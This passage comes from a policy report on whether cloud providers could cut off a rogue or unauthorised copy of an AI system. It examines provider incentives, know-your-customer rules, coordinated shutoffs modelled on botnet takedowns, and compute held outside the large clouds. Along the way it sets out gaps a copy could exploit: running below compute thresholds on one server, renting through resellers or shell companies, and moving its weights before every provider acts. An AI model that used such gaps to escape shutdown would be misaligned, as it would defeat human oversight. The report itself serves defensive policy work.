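| Oracle | $523 billion, November 2025 | More than half, if OpenAI's contract is worth the reported $300 billion | Partner in OpenAI's Stargate data centre project |
| Amazon | $244 billion for AWS, December 2025 | About 16% from a $38 billion OpenAI contract, plus an undisclosed amount from Anthropic | $8 billion committed to Anthropic by the end of 2024 |
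| CoreWeave | $56 billion, September 2025 | About two-thirds from OpenAI and Meta, if both use their contracts in full | OpenAI agreed to take $350 million of CoreWeave's shares |

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion with AWS over eight years. Amazon now has a large financial interest in two competing developers, so closing either one's account would reduce both Amazon's sales and the value of its investment.

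Oracle's loss from cutting off OpenAI would depend heavily on how long the cut-off lasted. OpenAI's reported contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over about five years, or $60 billion a year on average. Suspending OpenAI for a week would put roughly $1.2 billion of revenue at risk, which Oracle could survive. Ending the contract would cost Oracle most of the $300 billion and leave it with data centres it had borrowed heavily to build. Oracle could look for other tenants, but few companies need that much computing power.

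A provider also has reasons to act. Its contracts limit the damages its customers can claim, but those limits don't bind anyone else. Someone harmed by an AI system could sue the provider, and would have a stronger case if the provider had known of the danger and done nothing. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects hosting companies from liability for illegal content they store for customers, but only if they act quickly once they know about it. Providers also have reputations to protect. Microsoft employees had protested for months about its work for the Israeli military before it disabled Unit 8200's services.

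The threat of lawsuits gives a cloud provider less reason to cut off its biggest customers than its small, anonymous ones. AWS requires customers to cover its losses when a third party sues over their use of its services, and Google Cloud has a similar clause for uses that break its rules. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay such a bill, but a fraudster with a stolen credit card could not. Closing a small account also costs the provider less.

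Concern for its reputation can also discourage a provider from acting. If it shut down a leading developer over a warning that proved false, it would alarm its other customers. Businesses that use the developer's models would also lose access to them, and many of those businesses are the provider's customers.

For these reasons, a provider would probably not close a major developer's whole account unless the danger were obvious or a government ordered it to. It is more plausible that the provider would suspend only the project in which a model was misbehaving and leave the developer's other servers running, much as Microsoft disabled particular services for Unit 8200 but kept the rest of its business with the ministry. The developer would usually have to tell the provider which project to suspend.

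## Can know-your-customer rules tell providers whom to cut off?

A cloud provider can suspend an account without knowing who owns it. If the victim of an attack reports the network address it came from, the provider can check its logs to find the customer's machine that was using that address, and switch it off. But the same customer may have other accounts or open a new one. A provider that knows only an email address and a card number has little chance of recognising the customer.

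The provider also needs some idea of what the account is running. If a known company's agent has malfunctioned, calling the company may be enough to stop it. If no real company is behind the account, the provider has nobody to call and no good reason to give notice before cutting it off.

Most countries make banks verify who their clients are, to help catch money launderers. Researchers and governments have tried to extend these know-your-customer (KYC) rules to cloud providers. The US rule now in force is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy. It would miss a copy of a model running on one rented server.

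### What the proposals ask of providers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify who was renting their most advanced chips, which providers had no duty to do at the time. The scheme would apply only to customers that used very large amounts of compute, at first about as much as OpenAI needed to train GPT-4.

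The provider would ask such a customer for proof of incorporation, a registered address and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also collect the names, dates of birth, home addresses and government identification numbers of everyone who owned at least a quarter of the company or had substantial control over it. It would check these details against official registers, ask broadly what the compute was for, and watch for usage that did not fit the answer. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off the customer's access.

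Egan and Heim consider an AI system as a possible customer only in a footnote. They imagine a model that, like a computer worm, seeks more compute to copy itself, and they want providers to verify that anyone who gets compute is a legitimate legal entity. Their checks would cause such a system some trouble because it has no date of birth to give and might struggle to explain where its money came from. Under the scheme, a company with unclear funding might have to explain it or lose access. But a human partner with genuine documents could pass every check on the system's behalf.

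Even identity checks that a determined customer could get past would make an account easier to close. Under today's contracts, a well-behaved copy of an AI system may give the provider no grounds for suspension. If the provider required a verified identity, a copy that opened an account under a false one would have committed fraud, and AWS's standard contract already allows immediate suspension for fraud.

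*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives cloud providers four roles. As a securer, the provider protects a developer's weights and algorithms from theft, which also makes it harder for an unauthorised copy to start up elsewhere. As a record keeper, it stores the billing and usage data that investigators need after an incident to connect a machine with a person or company. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether their activity matches what they declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off compute for customers that break the rules.

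Airlines already do much of this for governments by keeping passenger records, checking identities and refusing to let some people board. Similarly, a cloud provider that detected a violation would take steps agreed in advance, such as reporting the customer to a regulator or limiting the customer's access. One of the paper's examples is disabling an AI system that spreads like a worm. Agreeing on these steps beforehand might shorten delays like the seven weeks Microsoft took to act against Unit 8200.

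Verifying how customers use their compute is the hardest part of a provider's role to do without reading their data. Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic hardware measurements are probably enough to distinguish training a large model from running inference at scale, and to measure how much compute each job has used. A provider can't currently learn what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities, without access to the customer's code and data. Without that access, it would also have difficulty telling a company's chatbot from a stolen copy of a model, because running either one is inference.

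Some providers offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware hides a customer's data even from the provider. Heim and colleagues hope that customers could one day use it to prove facts about their work without revealing anything else. Until then, it mostly leaves the provider with less information for deciding whom to cut off.

Heim and colleagues would also apply these duties to companies that run AI in their own data centres, so that a company could not avoid the duties by calling its use internal. This would give regulators better records, but the company would still be enforcing the rules on itself.

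### Why a training threshold misses a running copy

Egan and Heim proposed measuring each customer's use in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. Providers already bill for each hour a customer uses a chip, and they can convert those hours into FLOP without seeing what the customer is doing. The US government later chose 10^26 FLOP as its provisional threshold for reporting the training of large models.

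An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. If a training run gets 40% of that in practice, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would then take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A developer with 10,000 chips would reach it in about 289 days.

A finished model may need only one eight-chip server. The table compares the two, assuming equal efficiency and a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

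| | Training on 10,000 chips | A copy running on 8 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours in a year | 87.6 million | 70,080 |
| Rent per day | $480,000 | $384 |
| Time to half the threshold | 145 days | 495 years |
| Time to 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 990 years |

Egan and Heim suggest warning the provider when a customer reaches 50% of the threshold and again at 80%. The copy on one server would take about five centuries to trigger the first warning. They knew their scheme did not cover this case, because it dealt with the development of new models and left inference for later work.

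The scheme works better for training because large customers are hard to overlook. Egan and Heim point out that anyone who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, which will want to know who is paying. They expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. An unauthorised copy would be one of the many small customers below the threshold.

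Lowering the threshold far enough to include the copy would require providers to check many more customers. A provider that rented out 100,000 chips in groups of eight would have up to 12,500 customers to check, whereas the original scheme would cover only a handful of developers. Egan and Heim suggest a light identity check for everyone who rents servers and a full investigation above the threshold. Only the light check would apply to a copy on one server, and the UK's AI Security Institute already tests whether models can pass a simple one.

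A rogue deployment of thousands of agents would need many more chips and might show up in a provider's records as large-scale inference. But by then the system would have had time to spread, and the provider would have more accounts to find.

### US law up to December 2026

The first US attempt at know-your-customer rules for cloud providers was aimed at foreign hackers, who had been renting American servers, using them in attacks and moving on before investigators could obtain the records. Foreign resellers made this easier. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. The order required the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

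President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. It also directed the department to require foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their customers' identities.

In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers by collecting their names, addresses, payment details and network addresses. For American customers, the provider would only have had to establish that they were American. An AI system that used a US company would therefore have avoided most of the rule.

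Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order remained in force, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule under it on verifying customers' identities.

The government has since concentrated on export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and some other countries. For years these controls did not cover renting the chips. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a data centre in another country.

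BIS narrowed this gap a little on May 13, 2025, when it issued guidance warning that exporters and cloud providers might need a licence if they knew that a customer would train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. The guidance also listed warning signs to look for in customers, but it did not create a general duty to verify everyone who rented chips. The same day, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licences, and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

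Congress has considered a broader power. Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026) explains that the Remote Access Security Act would require foreigners to have a licence before using controlled technology through a cloud service. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it was last recorded in a Senate committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Cloud Security Act, which followed in June, would let providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

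Before Congress finished, BIS issued a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It regulates the rental of compute by controlling the chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips needs a licence if they know that an overseas data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of compute to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips, its owner or operator may then need a licence.

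The rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own any part of them. Data centres that were already selling significant compute to the listed companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one.

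Because this threshold measures capacity, it covers inference as well as training. It is also much stricter than the old one, since 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% efficiency. But one eight-chip server has only about 1% of the threshold capacity.

Suppose a copy of a model runs on one server in Ohio, and a company registered in Delaware pays the rent. The rule does not apply, because the amount of compute is too small, the server is in the United States and the customer is American. The rule also does not require providers to check whether a person or an AI system directs the customer.

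As of December 2026, a US cloud provider must investigate customers for export control purposes, and sanctions law forbids it to serve certain people and companies. No general law appears to require it to verify the identity of everyone who rents AI chips, or to find out whether an AI system is behind an account. Some chip licences add their own conditions. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for preventing unauthorised remote access also count under a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China.

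### Europe, the UK and China

The European Union also has no general identity rule for cloud customers. Its AI Act places duties on model developers and presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is a tenth of the American one from 2023, but one eight-chip server would still need 99 years to reach it.

Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have given investigators a faster way to get customer records. Authorities in one member state can order a cloud provider in another to hand over the data, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. This could help investigators trace an AI system across borders, but only if the provider collected accurate details.

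The UK regulates the security of cloud services, but it has no general requirement for providers to verify who their customers are.

China comes closer to a universal identity check. Its counter-terrorism law, in force since 2016, requires internet businesses to check clients' identities and refuse service to anyone whose identity is unclear. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 added real-name requirements for many network services. These rules should make it easier for a Chinese provider to link an account to a person, but the provider may still be unable to tell whether that person controls the software on the server.

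### What banks and resellers show

Banks have decades of experience with compulsory customer checks, with mixed results. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston that year. Some customers responded by arranging their payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress eventually made that a crime. Egan and Heim conclude that cloud regulators should be willing to impose serious penalties from the start.

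Large banks still fail to monitor their customers adequately. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to US charges over its money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for about six years. A cloud provider required to check its customers might likewise adopt the required procedures but do little actual checking.

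Even diligent banks have trouble with companies that hide their real owners. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed company-formation firms in more than 180 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. An AI system posing as an ordinary business might face its weakest check when setting up a company, before it contacted a cloud provider.

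Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of companies' true owners would reduce this problem. The Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025, so the register will not help a provider find out who really owns a company in Delaware.

Very few cloud customers need enough chips to train a leading model, which gives cloud providers one advantage over banks. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators could check some of these customers themselves. Investigators could not do this for every customer that rents a single server.

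A provider that rents servers through a reseller may not know who uses them. Suppose a provider rents 1,000 servers to a reseller, which rents them out to 300 customers. The provider's records list one customer for these servers, the reseller, and identify it correctly. If an AI system on one of the servers starts attacking other companies, the provider can turn off that server, but only the reseller may know who was using it and which other servers they rent. If the reseller does not answer, the provider can suspend the reseller's whole account and cut off up to 299 innocent customers, or keep the account open and risk leaving the system running on other servers.

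Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate a customer's subtenants where relevant. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to run their own identity checks. Both ideas depend on resellers being honest and competent, and each reseller in a chain is another place where the information can go wrong.

The same weakness already affects access to AI models. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. When someone resells access, the developer's records may identify the original account holder but not the attacker. Closing the account stops the attacker for a while, but the developer still does not know where the attacker will appear next.

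These cases involve people who misuse AI, and there is less evidence about AI systems that act on their own. But such a system would have to pass the same checks and could benefit from the same resellers.

### Privacy and cost

Many people have good reasons to rent a server without giving their home address. A journalist may need to protect a source, and a start-up may want to hide a project from a competitor that also owns the cloud service. A government could use the customer records to watch its critics. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the risk of government overreach and warn that some measures proposed by early 2024 might have been too broad.

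Supporters of these rules reply that regulators can confine them to the few companies that develop or run the most advanced models at scale. Those customers are mostly corporations, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. A provider would count chip-hours and look at how a customer's chips connect to each other, without reading the customer's code or data. It would keep most records to itself unless a government had legal grounds to ask for them.

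The cost of these rules is also disputed. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They expect cloud providers to spend much less, because only a handful of customers would be above the threshold and the providers that serve them are large companies that can afford the staff.

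Both replies assume that the rules apply only to customers who use a lot of computing power. They are convincing for rules meant to monitor the training of leading models, but providers couldn't use those rules to find a copy of an AI system running on one server. To find it, they would have to identify thousands of small customers, including many individuals, and the objections would then be much stronger.

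Providers might still be able to afford the checks if they applied only to customers renting AI chips. At $2 per chip-hour, an eight-chip server rented for a year brings in about $140,000, so a $1,000 check would take less than 1% of that revenue. A student who rents the same server for three hours pays $48, and no provider would spend $1,000 to check that student. Providers could run a cheap check at sign-up and a fuller one after a few weeks of continuous use. This would spare most short-term customers the fuller check, but it would also give an unauthorised copy those weeks to work and prepare to move elsewhere.

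## Could competing cloud providers cut off the same system at once?

A cloud provider can stop only the machines it controls, even if it knows which account to close. The largest AI developers now rent from several competing providers, and an unauthorised copy of a model could also rent from several, using different names. To stop such a system completely, all its providers would have to close its accounts at nearly the same time and keep them closed. Security companies and internet registries have coordinated in a similar way against networks of hacked computers, with partial success. No group of cloud providers has announced a plan for doing this to an AI system.

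### Where OpenAI and Anthropic run

OpenAI depended on a single cloud provider from 2019 to 2023, when its agreement with Microsoft required it to do all its training and inference on Azure, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. In February 2025, OpenAI had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 because it had run out of GPUs. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its control over where OpenAI placed new work, according to Sacra's *OpenAI diversifies cloud compute partners*, although OpenAI is still committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services.

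OpenAI has since spread its spending widely. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts its commitments to CoreWeave at $22.4 billion through 2029. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January OpenAI agreed to buy $10 billion of capacity from the AI chipmaker Cerebras.

Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner, but it also uses Google's TPUs on a large scale and has a contract with Microsoft.

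| Developer | Provider | Announced or reported commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | $300 billion |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $138 billion |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | $22.4 billion |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | $10 billion |
| OpenAI | Google | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Main provider |
| Anthropic | Google | Up to a million TPUs (October 2025), with more to follow |
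| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion (November 2025) |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Undisclosed |

These commitments cover different periods, and much of the capacity does not exist yet. They show how many companies would have to take part in a shutoff, but not how much of each developer's work runs on each cloud today.

The big cloud providers also sell developers' models to their own customers. Businesses can buy Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry. OpenAI can now sell its models through AWS and Google Cloud as well as Azure, according to Sacra's *OpenAI becomes cloud neutral supplier*. A joint shutoff would have to stop these sales as well as cut off the developer's own accounts.

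Providers would need to act together only if the developer could not or would not stop its own model, or if the system was a copy renting servers under other people's names.

### From one warning to five shutdowns

If an unauthorised copy of an AI system has spread to five providers, using a different company name at each, one provider has to notice it first. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) explains that cloud companies run logging services that collect the data needed to spot anomalies. However, each company can see only its own logs.

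That provider then has to give the other four something to search for, such as a payment card, a network address or a distinctive file. All five have to agree on which accounts belong to the system and suspend them together. If one provider acts an hour early, the copy has time to send its weights somewhere new. Afterwards, they have to refuse appeals from what may look like five unrelated, respectable companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) warned that the cloud industry's response to incidents might be fragmented because it had no central body to coordinate it.

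If each of five providers has a 90% chance of acting in time, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten providers, it falls to 35%. For a 95% chance that all five act in time, each would need about a 99% chance of doing so.

But the five companies' decisions would not be independent, because they would be looking at the same evidence, getting similar legal advice and perhaps waiting for the same government. In the extreme case, the evidence convinces either all of them or none. All five then act 90% of the time instead of 59%, but the other 10% of the time nobody acts. If the providers decided independently, nobody would act in only one in 100,000 cases.

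Competition could make a joint cutoff less likely. A provider that sees its rivals act may decide that the danger is over, or that it can take the business they turned away. If there are five providers, each acts 90% of the time, and exactly one holds out whenever the joint cutoff fails, then all five act together only half the time.

The number of providers that cut off service is also a poor measure of how much of the system survives. Suppose the copy uses 1,000 accelerators, divided unevenly among the five providers, and each instance of the model needs eight.

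| Provider that fails to act | Accelerators left | Capacity removed | Instances that can still run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 40% | 75 |
| B | 200 | 80% | 25 |
| C | 100 | 90% | 12 |
| D | 60 | 94% | 7 |
| E | 40 | 96% | 5 |

In every row, four of the five providers have cut the system off. Losing 96% of its capacity would make a commercial service almost useless to its customers, but an unauthorised copy would still have five working instances after the same loss, and any of them could try to rent more servers.

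It therefore makes sense to concentrate on the most reluctant provider. If four providers each act 90% of the time and the fifth only 50%, all five act together about 33% of the time. Raising the four willing providers to 99% increases that to 48%, but raising the reluctant one to 90% increases it to 59%.

### Joint takedowns of botnets

The closest precedents are campaigns against botnets, networks of hacked computers that criminals control remotely. In 2008, many botnets were controlled from servers at McColo, a hosting company in California. Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, had been warning about McColo for years. On November 12, after researchers gave evidence to the *Washington Post*, the two network companies that connected McColo to the internet both cut it off. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* reported that attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60%.

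Three days later, McColo found a reseller that connected it to the network of the Swedish company TeliaSonera. TeliaSonera cancelled the connection within hours of receiving complaints, but by then the owners of one large botnet had moved some of their control servers to Russia, according to Softpedia. The cutoff was partly undone because one company had not heard about it.

Another of McColo's botnets, Srizbi, came back for a different reason. Its infected computers were programmed to look for new web addresses if they lost contact, and the security company FireEye had been registering those addresses before the criminals could. *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* (Keizer, 2008) reported that the criminals regained control about two weeks after the McColo shutdown, once FireEye had stopped registering the addresses.

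The largest joint effort was against Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that infected millions of Windows machines from November 2008. Early versions generated 250 seemingly random web addresses a day and checked them for instructions. Microsoft, rival antivirus firms, academics and the registries that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which worked out each day's addresses in advance and blocked them or registered them first. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the rivals pooled their data at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which they accepted as neutral.

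The worm's author responded with a version that, starting on April 1, 2009, would choose from 50,000 addresses a day spread across more than 100 national and other registries. The group had less than three weeks to recruit the new registries. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that most agreed, but some would not block addresses without a court order. Because the list changed daily, even a one-day wait for a court was a problem.

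In March, the group missed two addresses by mistake, which let more machines upgrade to the new version. It blocked every address on April 1, but a week later the author sent out another update through direct connections between infected computers, which blocking addresses could not prevent. Around seven million machines were still infected that October. The group had largely kept the author from using the botnet, but it had not cleaned the machines, so it had to keep blocking addresses indefinitely. Some national registries eventually said they would stop helping.

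Later takedowns relied more on courts and police, but they had similar trouble making the results last. In October 2020 Microsoft used a court order and help from telecoms companies against the TrickBot botnet. Within about a week it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, including many that the operators had set up as replacements. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers of another botnet, Emotet, and later used them to remove its software from infected computers. Emotet's operators rebuilt it that November, partly through machines infected with TrickBot.

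Cloud providers would have a great advantage over the Conficker group because they control the machines and can switch them off, while the group could only stop other people's computers from receiving orders. But the group could calculate which addresses Conficker would try next, because researchers had decoded the program that generated them. Nobody could predict in this way the names an AI system would use to open its next accounts.

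### Voluntary agreements, government orders and contracts

The existing voluntary arrangement covers information sharing. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). In March 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in AI models, threats to them and worrying new abilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

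This agreement could help with the early steps of a joint shutoff, since a provider that found a stolen model would have an established way to warn some of its rivals. But the Frontier Model Forum treats incident response, meaning containment in real time, as separate from sharing information. The agreement also leaves out several companies that would have to act. Oracle, CoreWeave, Cerebras and SpaceX all supply OpenAI or Anthropic, and none was on Meserole's list.

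A government order could bind companies whether or not they belonged to any group. All the providers in the table of commitments above are American, so a US government order could in principle cover all of them. The government would still need to know what to order, and cloud providers have no binding duty to tell it who their customers are, as the think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out in June.

Governments have made more progress on reporting. California, New York and the European Union now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but the United States has no federal plan for responding to those reports, according to The Future Society, a policy organisation. California's law gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A copy of the system could move to another provider long before either deadline,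 though the deadlines may suit an investigation. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Contracts written in advance could be faster than either. Suppose OpenAI put the same clause in its agreements with all its cloud providers. If a named OpenAI executive and a government laboratory both confirmed that a model was running out of control, every provider would have to suspend the projects named by the executive and the laboratory within 30 minutes. No provider could restore those projects until both had signed a release. Providers' standard terms already let them suspend a dangerous customer, but this clause would require them to do it, set a deadline, and specify when the suspension could end.

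It would be difficult to decide who could trigger the clause. If OpenAI's consent were always necessary, the clause would be useless when OpenAI was the one refusing to act. If any single provider could trigger it, a company that sells competing models could shut down a rival. Requiring two of three independent parties to agree would reduce both risks. The providers would have no contract with the developer to rely on for copies running under false names, so they would also need an agreement among themselves.

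Other industries have prepared measures that take effect without new negotiations. Gruetzemacher compares them to circuit breakers, such as the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. He thinks companies and governments could set up similar measures for AI accidents now with fairly little political difficulty. He would also have systems disconnect by default if the mechanism itself were compromised. With a joint shutoff, an attacker could then take major AI services offline by disabling the coordinating body, so providers might reasonably resist that part.

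### Competition law and the cost of a mistake

An agreement among competitors to stop serving a customer can be an illegal boycott under US antitrust law. A joint cutoff by Google, Microsoft and Amazon could look like one, because all three have their own AI models and would be shutting down a company that competes with them.

Congress has partly dealt with this problem for cybersecurity. A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyber threats, and help each other deal with them, without breaking antitrust rules. But it expressly does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, and sharing a list of suspect accounts might look like both. The law expired in late 2025, and Congress renewed it temporarily about six weeks later. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer legal protections for sharing information about AI risks.

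Providers could share the evidence but decide separately, each under its own terms of service. This is legally safer because they would not be agreeing to boycott anyone, but one of them might decide differently. A government order would give the companies a stronger defence, since they would be obeying the law. A neutral body could also examine the evidence, much as Georgia Tech held the data on Conficker, so that no provider would have to rely on a competitor's account.

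A mistaken joint shutoff would also do more damage than a mistake by one provider. Railway's customer lost one cloud and moved to another within a day, which a company cut off by every provider could not do. The limits on damages in cloud contracts might not apply to a claim that the providers conspired, and US courts can triple the damages in antitrust cases.

The Conficker group had no special legal immunity when it took down websites. It sometimes took down legitimate ones, but it avoided serious trouble by restoring them quickly. Cloud providers could reduce their legal risk by suspending accounts without deleting anything, limiting the first suspension to a day or two, and having an independent reviewer ready to hear appeals. Reopening the accounts after that period would have to require a new decision, because a system that was still dangerous could wait out a suspension that ended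 automatically.

After Conficker, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, created a formal procedure for registries facing a security threat to ask to be excused from specific terms of their contracts. Piscitello adds that formal procedures should support voluntary cooperation without replacing it, because some people can help only informally.

### What emergency planners recommend

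Studies of how to respond to a loss of control over AI have so far given cloud providers little specific advice. In the RAND Europe report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want governments to track compute and consider making incident reports compulsory. They ask AI developers to write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They warn that these measures may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

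*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, puts more weight on prevention. They advise giving an AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and use cloud accounts as an example. An agent that can create accounts and manage credentials can allocate computing power to itself. Removing that ability would make a later shutoff easier because there would be fewer accounts to find. They also call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out, but don't say what the plans should contain.

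Gruetzemacher comes closest to describing a joint shutoff. His middle level of response includes closing particular computing clusters or entire cloud regions, and he wants governments to prepare for simultaneous shutdowns in several countries. Responders would keep these measures in place until they had eliminated the threat, because a surviving copy could start again as soon as the measures were eased. He also doubts that an incident too big for one data centre would be limited to two or three. If he is right, a plan covering only the two or three largest providers would be too small for the incidents that required it.

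*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes exercises that tested some of these decisions. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers during a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing. The officials spent time arguing over whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and negotiations with other countries moved too slowly.

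The exercises tested governments against human attackers, so they are only indirect evidence of how cloud companies would handle an AI system acting on its own. Cloud companies would probably face the same argument over whether the evidence was good enough, and would also worry about losing a customer to a rival. In the second half of each exercise, the organisers introduced an equally capable model with openly published weights and few safeguards. The officials lost the leverage they had had over the first developer, because criminals could run the new model wherever they could find chips.

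## How much computing power lies outside the large clouds?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive about three-fifths of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. Hundreds of smaller firms compete for the rest. They don't have enough chips to replace what a leading AI developer would lose if the large clouds closed its accounts, but many could host a single copy of a model.

### Shares of revenue and shares of chips

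Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher Synergy Research Group cited in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). AWS took 26% of this, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, about 61% in all. Their combined share had risen slowly for two years to reach 63% a year earlier, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Because the whole market grew by more than half between the two quarters, spending with all other providers rose from about $40 billion a quarter to about $66 billion.

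These figures are a poor guide to who has the AI chips. Much of the money pays for storage, databases and ordinary servers. Anthropic rents nearly all its hardware from other companies, yet it has 2% of the market, the same as CoreWeave. Meta owns a very large number of chips but has no cloud division, so it doesn't appear in the figures. Google keeps many of its chips for its own products, and Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out again.

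Epoch AI estimates that the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 totaled roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The five largest owners held 71% of it, so others held nearly six million. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some of these other owners.

| Owner | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 852,000 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 550,000 |
| Chinese companies, Nvidia chips bought officially | 400,000 |
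| Chinese companies, smuggled Nvidia chips | 300,000 to 1.6 million |
| Tesla | 120,000 (September 2025, for training) |
| Other cloud companies and all other owners | No full breakdown |

Chinese companies also own nearly all of Huawei's AI chips. The smuggled chips would be especially hard to trace in an emergency, since most seem to have reached China through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, and Nvidia's sales records would show only the first buyer.

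### Hundreds of small clouds

CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a market review by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 companies renting out GPUs in November 2025, up from 124 a year earlier. It rated 84 of them, which cover 95% of the market by volume according to Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), who helped write the review. The other 125 therefore share about 5%.

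A directory of GPU providers, viabandwidth (2026), lists 588 companies and capacity in 48 countries. But it could confirm from network evidence that only 157 of them operate machines directly, so counting companies greatly overstates the number of independent fleets.

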